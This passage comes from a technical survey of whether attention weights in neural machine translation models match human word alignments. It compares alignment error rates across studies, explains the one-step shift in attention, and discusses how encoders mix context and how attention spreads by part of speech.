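The test also covers only unusual words, so success with a name like "Pont-de-Buis" is little evidence that attention correctly aligns common words such as "has", "of" or "been". In a sample of 100 German words absent from a model's training text, Koehn and Knowles counted 40 names and 35 other nouns. Names and nouns are relatively easy to align, and Ghader and Monz found that attention matches gold links more closely for nouns than for verbs.

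### The first error rates

Luong and colleagues noted that nobody had yet assessed an attention model's alignments as a whole. They tested theirs on 508 English–German sentence pairs from the European Parliament, with gold alignments from RWTH Aachen University. They forced the models to produce the reference translations, linked each target word to the source word with the highest attention weight, and scored the links by alignment error rate (AER).

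Some of their models used local attention, which covers only the source positions within ten places of a chosen centre, whereas global attention covers the whole sentence. In the monotonic version of local attention, the centre advances by one position with each target word. In the predictive version, the decoder estimates the centre's position.

| Model | AER | BLEU, with unknown words replaced |
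|---|---|---|
| Global attention, location-based | 0.39 | 19.3 |
| Local attention, monotonic | 0.34 | 20.4 |
| Local attention, predictive | 0.36 | 20.9 |
| Eight models combined | 0.34 | 23.0 |
| Berkeley aligner | 0.32 | – |

Luong and colleagues called the scores comparable to those of the Berkeley aligner. The result was notable because training had not rewarded correct links, and the one-link rule kept the models from reproducing links from one German word to several English ones.

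The location-based model, whose alignments they considered poor, still reached an AER of 0.39, only 0.07 worse than the statistical Berkeley aligner. Either AER separates good alignments from poor ones less sharply than the unknown-word gains do, or the Berkeley aligner did badly on this test. They also reported no AER for global attention that compares the decoder's state with the encoder states, the design closest to that of Bahdanau and colleagues.

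The other detail is which target word each row of weights is assigned to. Except in the location-based model, Luong and colleagues assigned each row to the word the decoder had just received as input, rather than the word it was about to predict. Changing this convention shifts every extracted link by one target word, so it can change the AER drastically even when the model stays the same.

The table also shows that better translation did not always come with better alignment. The predictive version of local attention translated slightly better than the monotonic version but aligned slightly worse. Combining eight models raised BLEU to 23.0, but the AER was no better than the monotonic model's.

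### Six translation directions

By 2017, other methods relied on attention for alignments. Koehn and Knowles mention systems that used the weights to consult bilingual dictionaries or to keep track of which source words a model had already covered. To find out whether attention was suitable for this, they tested translation models that the University of Edinburgh had released after a 2016 competition. These were recurrent models with attention that worked on pieces of words.

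Koehn and Knowles let the models translate freely and compared the attention weights with links from fast_align, which they had trained on the same parallel text as the models. The table gives the match score and the probability mass score for each language paired with English.

| Language | Match, into English | Match, from English | Probability mass, into English | Probability mass, from English |
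|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |

In five directions, attention and fast_align chose the same source word for roughly three quarters of the target words. Some of the disagreement must come from fast_align's own errors, so even a perfect alignment would differ from it on many words. Attention with a match score of 77% could therefore align about as well as fast_align, or somewhat better or worse. Agreement was lower when measured by probability mass. More than a third of the attention fell on source words that fast_align had not linked to the target word, even in the directions with high match scores.

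German–English was completely different. In the heatmap that Koehn and Knowles print for this direction, all the strong weights are one position away from the expected links. If two sentences had the same word order and each target word's greatest weight fell on the neighbour of the right source word, the weights would still form a clean diagonal, but the match score would be close to zero. Only a reader who knew both languages, or checked against an aligner, would notice the error.

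Despite the shift, Koehn and Knowles describe translation quality as high in both directions between German and English. Elsewhere in the article, a German–English model from the Edinburgh release scored 34.5 BLEU on news text, the same as the phrase-based statistical system they compared it with.

They knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift, though later work traced such shifts to the model computing its weights before it knows the target word. They called the German–English result an outlier but said they had seen equally large divergences under other data conditions. Other German–English models aligned words moderately well, so the language pair itself was not the cause.

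Weights that are shifted regularly also still contain information about which words correspond. If every weight is one position off, moving the rows of the attention matrix by one recovers most of the links. The 14.9% therefore measures how badly the usual reading of the heatmap fails, not how much alignment information the weights contain.

### The effect of one extra connection

Ghader and Monz called the correspondence between attention and alignment a "commonly held assumption" and tested it on the same 508 sentence pairs as Luong and colleagues, translating from German into English. They trained two models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. Both had four recurrent layers and global attention that scored source positions by a dot product. One also had input feeding, which Luong and colleagues had introduced. After each step, the decoder receives the vector that combines its state with the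 context vector as part of its next input, so the model can take its earlier attention into account when it computes new weights.

| | Without input feeding | With input feeding | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Attention loss | 0.46 | 0.25 | – |
| BLEU, 2016 news test | 22.25 | 25.83 | – |
| BLEU, the 508 aligned sentences | 23.85 | 27.18 | – |

Input feeding lowered the error rate by more than a third. The attention loss, which accounts for the whole distribution of weights, fell by almost half, so the improvement extended beyond the highest weight in each row.

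Translation improved too, by 3.6 BLEU on the 2016 news test, but better alignment may not be the cause, because input feeding changes more than alignment. Luong and colleagues had pointed out that it also creates a very deep network, in which the output of each step passes through all the layers of the next. The extra depth could improve translation by itself. Ghader and Monz also found, for individual parts of speech, that closer agreement with the gold links did not consistently go with better prediction.

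In *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, Peter, Nix and Ney (2017) tested how alignment relates to translation quality by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the attention parameters of trained models. Small amounts did little harm. As the noise grew, alignment accuracy and BLEU fell together, with a correlation of 0.995 for a model trained on parliamentary debates and 0.992 for one trained on another collection.

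This is good evidence that the models needed their attention mechanism, because the noise affected nothing else directly. But the experiment compares a model only with damaged copies of itself, so it does not show that a model must match human links to translate well. Noise destroys whatever pattern of attention the decoder has learned to use, and it would presumably do just as much harm to a decoder that relies on weights one position off. The German–English model of Koehn and Knowles translated well despite a very low match score.

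### Which figures can be compared

Peter and colleagues also measured AER on 504 German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament. For this they turned the weights into links in both directions and merged the results. The table lists all the early comparisons.

| Study | Direction | Architecture | Standard of comparison | Result for attention | Statistical aligners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
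| Bahdanau and colleagues | English–French | Recurrent, two-way encoder | Inspection of four heatmaps | No score | – |
| Luong and colleagues | English–German | Recurrent, four layers, global or local attention | Gold alignment, 508 pairs | AER 0.34–0.39 | Berkeley 0.32 |
| Koehn and Knowles | Five directions | Recurrent, pieces of words | fast_align on the model's output | Match 72.5–78.0% | – |
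| Koehn and Knowles | German–English | Same | Same | Match 14.9% | – |
| Ghader and Monz | German–English | Recurrent, four layers, no input feeding | Gold alignment, 508 pairs | AER 0.60 | GIZA++ 0.31 |
| Ghader and Monz | German–English | Same, with input feeding | Same | AER 0.37 | GIZA++ 0.31 |
| Peter and colleagues | German–English | Recurrent, two-way encoder | Gold alignment, 504 pairs | AER 0.381 | Berkeley 0.205, GIZA++ 0.210, fast_align 0.279 |

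The match scores cannot be converted into alignment error rates (AER), so a match of 77% does not correspond to an AER of 0.23. The scores come from different sentences and from comparison with automatic alignments, which may contain errors. They also leave out target words without a link.

The error rates are closer to one another because the studies computed them against nearly the same gold alignments. Small differences between studies still mean little, because Luong and colleagues translated into German and the others into English, only Peter and colleagues merged links from two directions, and the training texts differed. When Peter and colleagues trained their model on the other collection instead of parliamentary debates, its AER on the same test rose from 0.381 to 0.418.

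Comparisons within a study are safer, but they depend on how well the statistical aligner performed. Attention had an error rate between 0.34 and 0.39 in all three studies, apart from the model without input feeding, while the aligners varied more. The Berkeley aligner had an error rate of 0.32 for Luong and colleagues and 0.205 for Peter and colleagues. GIZA++ had 0.31 for Ghader and Monz but 0.210 for Peter and colleagues, close to the later result of Zenkel and colleagues. The 2015 claim that attention was comparable to a statistical aligner therefore depended heavily on a weak result for the aligner. Training text may explain part of the difference, since Peter and colleagues trained their aligners on parliamentary debates, the same kind of text as the test. Their attention model had this advantage too, but its error rate was still nearly twice that of the aligners.

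A later experiment with more uniform conditions supports the less favourable estimate. Ding and colleagues trained recurrent models on three language pairs and extracted links the same way for each. On the 508 German–English sentence pairs, attention had an AER of 0.428 when translating into English, 0.475 when translating into German, and 0.369 after the two directions were merged. The merged figure for fast_align on the same data was 0.270. On English–French, the pair in the original heatmaps, merged attention scored 0.258. This is lower than for German, but the French gold alignment is more lenient, and Li lists 0.105 for fast_align there. Attention therefore did worse relative to fast_align on French than on German.

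Recurrent attention models recovered a large share of the gold links without any training in alignment, though a well-trained statistical aligner recovered more. The neural models also varied widely, which matters more to anyone reading a heatmap. Adding one connection to a model lowered its alignment error rate from 0.60 to 0.37. Two models from the same release, which translated between the same two languages in opposite directions, matched fast_align on 77.2% and 14.9% of words. Neither a model's general design nor its translation quality was enough to show whether its heatmaps could serve as alignments, so each trained model had to be checked separately.

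## Attention is computed before the target word is known

A statistical aligner such as GIZA++ can use a target word to find the corresponding source words, but a translation model must compute its attention weights before it produces the target word. This causes some of the disagreement between attention and gold alignments. Researchers have tested how much by including the target word in the attention computation, and by using the weights from the next decoding step.

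### A forecast of what to translate next

Statistical translation systems usually included a reordering model, which estimated which part of the source to translate next. *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (Liu, Utiyama and colleagues, 2016) argues that attention does the same job. When attention is computed at step i, the target word yᵢ has not been generated, so the weights can only forecast which source words the decoder will need. A conventional aligner can use the whole target sentence, including the words after the one it is linking.

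In the invented example "ich habe das Buch gelesen", an English translation that begins with "I" could continue with "have", whose source is "habe", or with "read", whose main source is "gelesen". The decoder computes one row of weights for both possibilities. Weights of 0.45 on "habe" and 0.30 on "gelesen" are a sensible forecast, but if the reference continues with "read", the highest-weight rule picks "habe" and misses the sure link to "gelesen".

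On a Chinese–English test set, Liu and colleagues measured an alignment error rate of 50.6% for attention and 30.6% for GIZA++. In one sentence, the attention for "following" was strongest on the name Pinochet instead of the Chinese word for "follow", and the attention for the full stop was strongest on a word meaning "in". GIZA++ linked both correctly. These examples fit the argument but don't rule out other causes. Under this argument, errors should also be scattered across points where several continuations are plausible, but Koehn and Knowles found a regular one-position shift.

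### What the decoder has read

Decoders differ in how much of the translation so far they use to compute attention weights. The decoder published by Bahdanau and colleagues uses neither the word it is about to generate nor the word just before it. For example, when the next word is "the", the third word of "I read the book", the decoder scores the source positions with its state s₂, which it computed from s₁, the word "I" and the context vector c₂. The word "read" enters the calculation only after the weights for "the" are final.

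Liu and colleagues note this in a footnote and add that the New York University tutorial implementation they built on does pass the latest word to attention. Peter and colleagues achieve the same result by updating the decoder state with each new word at the end of the step. Luong and colleagues' decoder updates its state with "read" before it computes the weights for "the". A Transformer decoder also receives the latest word before it computes cross-attention.

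In all these later designs, each row of weights could be assigned to either the target word the decoder has just read or the one it is about to produce. Luong and colleagues chose the word just read in their content-based models, which compare the decoder state with each encoder state, but not in their location-based model.

They give no reason, but the formulas suggest one. A dot product is large when two vectors are similar, and a decoder state that has just processed "the" may well resemble the encoder state at "das". Location-based attention does not compare decoder states with encoder states.

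Attending to the source word just translated can still help the decoder predict the next target word. The encoder of Luong and colleagues reads the source backwards, so by the time it reaches "das" it has already processed "gelesen" and "Buch". A decoder that has written "the" and attends to "das" therefore also receives information about "Buch", which it needs next. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) proposes more generally that models can learn one-position shifts if the encoder passes relevant information to neighbouring positions.

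### Giving attention the target word

Peter and colleagues tested directly whether the missing word matters. Their method, target foresight, adds the vector tᵢ of the word that the model is about to produce to the attention score, with its own trained matrix V:

$$e_{ij}=v^{\top}\tanh(W s_{i-1}+U h_j+V t_i).$$

Such a model cannot translate a new sentence, because it needs every target word in advance, but it can align an existing translation.

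With ordinary training, the alignments were useless. Training rewards correct prediction of the target word, and the attention weights could now carry information about that word to the output. The network learned to encode the word in patterns of weights. It reproduced the target word in nearly all cases, but the weights had no meaningful correlation with the correct links. Neither adding noise nor starting from a trained translation model helped.

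Two changes to the training prevented the coding. In one experiment, Peter and colleagues froze a trained model's encoder and decoder and trained only the attention layer for another 2,000 iterations, so the decoder could not learn to use a new code. In the other, they also trained the attention weights to match links from a statistical aligner.

| Training | AER without the target word | AER with the target word |
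|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 38.1% | 33.9% (encoder and decoder frozen) |
| Translation and given links | 29.8% | 19.0% |

The second row better measures what the target word contributes, because both models learned from given links. The difference is 10.8 points. Adding the target word also brought the neural model's error rate below those of GIZA++ (21.0%) and the Berkeley aligner (20.5%), although only those two programs had the test sentences in their training data.

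A translation system can predict the next word's part of speech before it computes attention. In *Target Foresight based Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a network that makes this prediction and passes it to attention. To limit the damage from wrong predictions, the network passes on an average of the vectors for all parts of speech, weighted by their probabilities. Its top prediction was correct for about 75% of words. On 900 Chinese–English sentence pairs, alignment error rate (AER) fell from 49.7% to 42.6%, and average BLEU on three other test sets rose from 33.55 to 35.28.

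| Kind of target word | Share of words | AER, ordinary attention | AER, with predicted part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 30.1% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Verbs | 12.4% | 37.1% | 33.9% |
| Adjectives | 9.4% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Prepositions | 14.7% | 84.0% | 77.0% |
| Determiners | 10.1% | 80.2% | 76.5% |
| Punctuation | 8.0% | 91.7% | 66.5% |
| Others | 15.3% | 53.6% | 39.1% |

Punctuation improved most, probably because knowing that the next word is a punctuation mark nearly identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. Some of the overall gain may come from the added network, which has 27 million parameters and its own attention mechanism. Adding a layer to the ordinary model did not improve translation, but Li and colleagues give no AER for that model.

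### Reading the weights one step later

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, left the Transformer unchanged and reassigned its rows of weights. For "I read the book", the decoder takes five steps, including one that ends the sentence:

| Step | Word read | Word produced | Usual reading: row belongs to | Shifted reading: row belongs to |
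|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | I | I | – |
| 2 | I | read | read | I |
| 3 | read | the | the | read |
| 4 | the | book | book | the |
| 5 | book | (end) | – | book |

Let Wᵢⱼ be the attention weight on source position j at step i in one decoder layer, averaged over that layer's heads. The usual score for linking target word i to source word j is Wᵢⱼ. Shift-Att, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead uses Wᵢ₊₁,ⱼ, which the decoder computes after reading target word i. Both methods link each target word to the source word with the highest score.

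The method also requires choosing a layer, which Chen and colleagues do without gold alignments. They train one model for each translation direction and extract an alignment from each model's six layers. They then compare all 36 pairings on held-out text and keep the two layers whose alignments agree best. This selected the third layer for every language pair. They merge the alignments from the two directions with the grow-diagonal method.

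The table gives AER in per cent. The weights for the usual reading come from the fifth layer, which works best for that reading according to Garg and colleagues.

| Language pair | Direction | Usual reading | Shift-Att | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | into English | 33.3 | 20.9 | 18.8 |
| | from English | 36.5 | 25.7 | 19.6 |
| | merged | 28.1 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| French–English | into English | 27.5 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
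| | from English | 23.6 | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| | merged | 16.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Romanian–English | into English | 33.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| | from English | 35.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| | merged | 30.9 | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| Chinese–English | into English | 36.9 | 28.1 | 19.6 |
| | from English | 40.3 | 27.3 | 23.3 |
| | merged | 28.9 | 20.2 | 18.5 |

On the three European pairs, the merged error rate fell by 7.0 to 10.2 points without retraining. Shift-Att nearly matched GIZA++ on German and French and beat it on Romanian. Chen and colleagues inspected individual sentences and saw particular improvement at the beginning, where, under the usual reading of attention, the decoder has received little or none of the translation.

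The shift helps only in the right layers. These are the AERs of Shift-Att for each layer of the German–English models:

| Direction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| From English | 27.4 | 31.3 | 25.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

The fifth layer has an alignment error rate (AER) of 33.3% into English under the usual reading and 80.5% under the shifted one. Its weights correspond to the word the decoder is about to produce, while the third layer's correspond to the word it has just read. If the weights of all layers are averaged first, shifting raises AER from 39.8% to 45.5% on German–English and from 21.2% to 55.1% on French–English.

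A further experiment supports this division between layers. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to recover a word from the decoder's internal state, choosing among the words of the same sentence. The networks identified the input word more than 98% of the time from any layer. Their accuracy for the output word was low in the lower layers and reached only 83.5% in the best layer.

Training also changes which word a layer's attention weights align. In the German–English model, the fourth layer at first aligned the input word and later moved towards the output word. The two lowest layers began to align the input word only as translation improved.

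Chen and colleagues used the better alignments to insert dictionary translations while the model was translating, which requires knowing which source word the latest output word translates. Replacing the usual way of reading alignments from attention with Shift-Att raised BLEU from 33.7 to 34.3 for translation into English and from 26.5 to 26.8 for translation into German, though only the gain into English was statistically significant.

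They conclude that attention weights are sufficient for accurate alignment if one chooses the right step and layer. Accurate here means that the weights agree with human-annotated links, not that they caused the model's word choices. The decoder computes the weights that align "read" after it has written "read", so those weights can affect only the words that follow.

### The German–English shift and the 0.60 error rate

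The same mechanism may explain why the German–English model tested by Koehn and Knowles matched fast_align on only 14.9% of words. The model was built with Nematus, which was based on the New York University code, so its decoder read the previous target word before computing the weights. If the weights corresponded to that word, most rows would point to the wrong source word under the usual reading. A drop this large is plausible, because a good Transformer layer also scores badly when its rows are shifted by one step.

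The direction of the shift is less certain. If the weights follow the previous target word, the row for "relationship" should point to "das" and the row for "between" to "Verhältnis". Koehn and Knowles describe the points as "off by one position" without naming the direction. A user reports in the fast.ai forum thread *Unexpected attention weights (from translate.ipynb)* that a French–English model attended to "des" for "components" instead of the expected word, "composantes", which comes next. This shift is in the predicted direction, but the example is a single word from a different model.

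A difference in word order between the two languages would distinguish the two possible kinds of shift. Koehn and Knowles's example sentence ends with "ist seit Jahren gespannt" in German and "has been stretched for years" in English. If each row follows the previous target word, the row for "for" should give the most weight to "gespannt", the source of "stretched". If the weights are instead displaced by one source position, that row should give the most weight to "ist" or "Jahren", the neighbors of "seit", which is the source of "for". Koehn and Knowles report neither this comparison nor a score for rows read one step later, so the explanation remains an inference.

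Even if this explanation is correct, the order of computation is not the whole cause. The English–German model from the same release computed its weights in the same order and still agreed with fast_align on most words. The order makes a shift possible, but something in training must determine whether it occurs. The changing fourth layer in the Transformer shows that training can have such an effect, but no experiment has shown what caused the shift in the Edinburgh model.

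The case for a shift is weaker for the model without input feeding, for which Ghader and Monz measured an AER of 0.60. That model used a dot-product score, one of the content-based functions for which Luong and colleagues assigned the weights to the input word. Ghader and Monz instead assign each word the weights computed when the model generates it, and they mention no correction. Some of the 0.60 could therefore come from using the wrong row of weights.

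But their input-feeding model used the same score and reading, and its AER was 0.37. A shift can explain the difference only if input feeding changed which word the weights followed. This is possible because input feeding gives the decoder information about where it attended in the previous step, which makes attending there again less useful. But an AER of 0.60 is well below the 0.80 or more that Transformer layers reach when every row is one step out. That figure would fit either a mixture of shifted and unshifted rows or weights that were less accurate. Rescoring the model with the rows moved by one would help distinguish these explanations.

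### Errors that remain

Correcting the step does not make attention as accurate as a statistical aligner. On French–English, Shift-Att still has more than twice the error rate of GIZA++ in each direction (17.1% against 7.1% into English). The two come close only after the alignments from both directions are merged, which requires a second translation model. On Chinese–English, GIZA++ is more accurate in both directions and after merging.

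The encoder may cause some of the remaining errors, because it mixes information from different words before attention weights them. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* tested this by removing the encoder from a Transformer, so that each source position held only a vector for its own word and a marker of its place in the sentence. AER improved slightly on German–English, from 0.43 to 0.41, but worsened on Chinese–English, from 0.43 to 0.46. BLEU fell by 3.1 and 2.4 points respectively. Without an encoder, attention also has to gather the context the encoder would have supplied, and the weights were more widely spread in every layer. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of mixing, but it gives little reason to think that removing the mixing would bring attention close to word alignment.

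The high error rates for prepositions and determiners suggest another cause. Li and colleagues point out that a decoder can often predict common function words from the words it has already generated, even when the context vector is of little use. Training then does little to correct the attention weights for those words. Supplying the target word earlier would not change this, because the model would still need little information from the corresponding source word.

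## Where attention goes when it leaves the aligned word

Even when a decoder has settled which source word to translate next, it may need information from other source words. The choice between "reads" and "read", for example, depends on the subject. The German verb "treffen" usually means "meet", but with the object "Entscheidung" (decision) it means "make". Bahdanau and colleagues pointed to a similar case in "l'homme", where the form of the article depends on the noun. The decoder can get this information by putting attention weight on the other word, or from the encoder's representation of the word being translated, if the encoder has already included it there. An attention heatmap shows only the first route, as a departure from the alignment.

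### Attention by part of speech

In the 508 German–English sentence pairs, Ghader and Monz measured how much attention weight fell on the source words that annotators had linked to each target word. The average was 54%, but it varied widely with the target word's part of speech.

| Target word | Examples | Attention on linked words |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 2, two | 73% |
| Nouns | market, system | 68% |
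| Adjectives | large, latest | 66% |
| Punctuation | ; . | 55% |
| Adverbs | only, whenever | 50% |
| Conjunctions | and, or | 50% |
| Verbs | come, including | 49% |
| Adpositions | in, on, of | 47% |
| Determiners | the, a | 45% |
| Pronouns | she, they | 45% |
| Particles | 's, off, up | 36% |

The order makes linguistic sense. "Zwei" translates as "two" in almost any sentence, whereas the "up" of "give up" often has no German word of its own.

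Nouns had some of the most concentrated attention, as measured by entropy, while attention for verbs was more spread out. Nouns with high entropy also tended to have a high attention loss. Even without a gold alignment, a reader can therefore take a blurred row for a noun in the heatmap as a sign that its alignment is likely to be poor.

Ghader and Monz ran an automatic parser on the German sentences and grouped the attention weight on unlinked words by the words' grammatical roles. The percentages in the last column are shares of this weight, not of all attention.

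| Target word | Attention on unlinked words | Main recipients of that attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 32% | Punctuation 16%, prepositional complements 12%, attributive adjectives and numbers 10%, determiners 10% |
| Verbs | 51% | Adverbials, including negation, 16%, punctuation 14%, auxiliaries 9%, objects 9%, subjects 9% |
| Conjunctions | 50% | Punctuation 28%, adverbials 11%, members of a coordination 10% |

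Several of the words that receive this attention could help translate the verb. An auxiliary indicates an English verb's tense, a subject indicates its number, and an object sometimes indicates its meaning. But subjects and objects together receive only 18% of the 51% that leaves the aligned word, or about 9% of all the attention for verbs.

The table also lacks a baseline, because Ghader and Monz do not report how common each role is in the German text. If one token in eight were a punctuation mark, randomly distributed weight would put 12.5% on punctuation, close to the 14% for verbs. The verb figures are therefore compatible with attention going preferentially to grammatically related words, but do not establish it.

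Attention to punctuation is the hardest to explain. German puts a comma before most subordinate clauses, so a comma might help the decoder choose a conjunction, but it is little help in choosing a noun. Some of this weight may instead regulate how much the source contributes compared with the target words already written. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) attribute this function to weight on uninformative source tokens in Transformers.

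### Whether verbs need the extra attention

The attention loss for verbs was nearly twice that for nouns. Some of this gap comes from the minimum loss for words with several links, which would average about 0.14 for verbs and 0.07 for nouns if no word had more than two. But the shares of 49% and 68%, which this minimum does not affect, also show a large gap.

Despite their worse alignment, verbs had a lower prediction loss than nouns, meaning the model gave reference verbs a higher probability on average than reference nouns. Among verbs, attention loss and prediction loss had only a low rank correlation. Ghader and Monz concluded that attention to source words other than the aligned one "is necessary for translating verbs".

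The correlation does not show that verbs need attention on words other than the linked one. It measures how similarly verbs rank by attention loss and by prediction loss. If verbs needed attention elsewhere, those whose attention stayed on the linked word should be harder to predict, and the correlation should be negative. It should be near zero if the stray weight made no difference, or if it helped with some verbs and hurt with others. Testing for need requires an intervention, which Ghader and Monz did not try. One could move a verb's attention onto its linked word and check whether the verb becomes less probable.

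The comparison with nouns has a different weakness, because verbs may be easier to guess. Ghader and Monz used a tag set with no separate class for auxiliaries, so common words such as "has" and "will" presumably count as verbs. Nouns are spread over many more words, which makes each one less probable. The model also always had the preceding words of the reference translation. After "the committee will have to", an English speaker could list the likely verbs without seeing any German.

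Translation models often rely on earlier target words to predict the next one. In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) measured this in a Transformer by replacing one word's input vector with zeros and recording how far the probability of the next target word fell. They did this for each source word and each earlier target word, then compared the largest fall from each group. About three in ten target words depended more on an earlier target word than on any source word. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", for example, "a" depended mainly on "is".

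Words that depended mainly on the target side were also much harder to align. Li and colleagues linked each German–English target word to the source word whose removal hurt its prediction most, and the alignment error rate (AER) was 65.2% for these words and 33.9% for the others. fast_align, which has no decoder, also did worse on these words (38.5% against 22.6%), so part of the difference comes from the words themselves. Li and colleagues do not break down the results by part of speech, so the share of verbs in either group is unknown.

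Two papers give reasons to doubt that models generate verbs mainly from target-side context. In *Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) offered the intuition that content words, which include most verbs, rely more on the source, and function words more on the target. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports an experiment that supports only the part about content words. With all attention weights set to zero, a model reproduced none of its original content words and only 9% of its function words, all of them commas.

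Verbs therefore need something from the source sentence. But setting every weight to zero removes the aligned word along with the rest, so the experiment does not show whether the auxiliaries, subjects and objects matter. Ghader and Monz showed that attention for verbs is broad and that the model can still predict well when attention is broad. Not every departure from the gold alignment is therefore a mistake, but their results do not establish that the departures are useful.

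The same caution applies to pronouns and particles, which also had both spread-out attention and fairly low prediction losses. Ghader and Monz considered that the spread might mean the model had failed to learn where to focus, but took the low losses as support for the view that it was attending to several relevant places. However, the preceding words of the translation can also keep the loss low, since "up" is a likely next word after "she gave" wherever the attention falls.

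### Ambiguous nouns

Words with several meanings offer a more specific test, because choosing the right translation requires context. The German noun "Stelle" can mean a job or a location. If decoders collected context through attention, they would put less weight on "Stelle" and more on the words around it than they do for ordinary nouns. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) started from this hypothesis in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*.

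Tang and colleagues trained a recurrent model and a Transformer on 5.9 million German–English sentence pairs, then had them translate 6,330 sentences that each contained an ambiguous noun, covering 84 noun senses in all. They used fast_align to find the step at which the model translated the noun, and recorded the attention weight on the noun at that step. For the Transformer, they took the highest weight among the eight heads in each layer and averaged these over the eight layers.

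| Model | Weight on ambiguous nouns | Weight on all nouns | Weight on all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The ambiguous nouns received slightly more attention weight than nouns in general, contrary to the prediction. The recurrent model still chose the right sense in 80.2% of cases and the Transformer in 85.5%, after a manual check of the doubtful ones. Tang and colleagues inferred that the encoder had already gathered the context into its state at the noun, where the decoder could use it.

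The recurrent result is easier to interpret because that model has only one set of weights per step. Its difference of 0.01 is too small to show that ambiguity attracts attention to the noun, but it is evidence against a large shift towards context. The Transformer figure is weaker evidence because it keeps only the highest weight in each layer, so one head could put 0.74 on the noun while the other seven attended to context. In the "Stelle" sentence, the Transformer's last layer gave weight to "garantiert" (guaranteed) and "Leuten" (people) when the model wrote "job". The recurrent model also translated the word correctly, with only a little weight on "Leuten".

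Accuracy rose with the weight on the noun, which Tang and colleagues took as further support. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the models often left the noun untranslated when the weight was below 0.3, which lowers accuracy for a reason unrelated to word senses. In some sentences, fast_align may also have picked the wrong target word, which would lower both the recorded weight and the recorded accuracy.

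A year later, the same researchers tested the encoder's role directly in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019). They trained a small network to judge whether a proposed translation fitted an ambiguous noun in its sentence. The network received one vector for the noun and one for the translation, and they varied where the noun's vector came from.

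| Source of the noun's vector | Recurrent, German–English | Transformer, German–English | Recurrent, German–French | Transformer, German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 63.1% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Encoder state | 94.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Decoder state | 97.5% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

A word embedding is the vector that a model stores for a word. It is the same in every sentence, so a network given only the embedding can do no better than predict the word's most frequent sense. The encoder state at the noun raised accuracy by 23 to 34 points. The decoder state, which the model computes after attending to the source, added at most 3.4 more. Most of the information about the sense was therefore present before cross-attention. The experiment cannot show that the decoder used this information, but otherwise the decoder would have needed another source for it.

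The Transformer encoder's self-attention over the source words showed the shift that the 2018 study had looked for in the decoder. In the first layer of the German–English model, 87% of the ambiguous German nouns attended most to themselves. From the second layer on, the weight moved to the surrounding words, which received more weight from ambiguous nouns than from other nouns.

Some of the off-link attention that Ghader and Monz measured for verbs could also reflect a limitation of their encoder rather than a property of verbs. Their encoder read the sentence in one direction only, so the state at a word contained nothing about the words on one side of it, and the decoder had to get that information from other positions. The recurrent model of Tang and colleagues began with a layer that read in both directions, but no experiment has compared verbs under the two designs.

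### What an encoder state contains

Because encoder states also carry context, weight on position j does not show that the decoder used word j. A simplified encoder shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that each encoder state hⱼ is a mixture of vectors vₖ, one for each source word, in proportions mⱼₖ. The context vector for target word i is then

$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j=\sum_k\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}m_{jk}\Big)v_k.$$

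The share of source word k in the context vector is the sum in brackets, which depends on both the attention weights and the mixing proportions. In a hypothetical example with only two source words, "Stelle" and "Leuten" have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The state at "Stelle" is 60% "Stelle" and 40% "Leuten", and the state at "Leuten" is 30% "Stelle" and 70% "Leuten". The share of "Stelle" is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and that of "Leuten" is 0.46. The two words contribute almost equally, although the heatmap shows a ratio of four to one.

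If the two states were identical mixtures, the attention weights would not affect the result. Real encoders transform the vectors in more complicated ways, so there are no fixed proportions for correcting a heatmap.

Encoder states differ considerably from the embeddings of the words at their positions. Ghader and Monz (2019) measured this in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*. They found the ten vectors most similar to each encoder state and counted how many of the corresponding words were also among the ten nearest neighbours of the embedding of the word at that position. The overlap was 18% to 24% in recurrent models, where it fell to 14% to 19% for nouns, and 33% to 37% in Transformers.

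In the Transformers, 67% to 74% of the neighbours were synonyms, antonyms, or broader or narrower terms of the original word in a lexical database, so the earlier percentages do not mean that a state has lost four fifths of the information about its word. The state at "Stelle" probably still represents "Stelle", but in the sense that fits the sentence.

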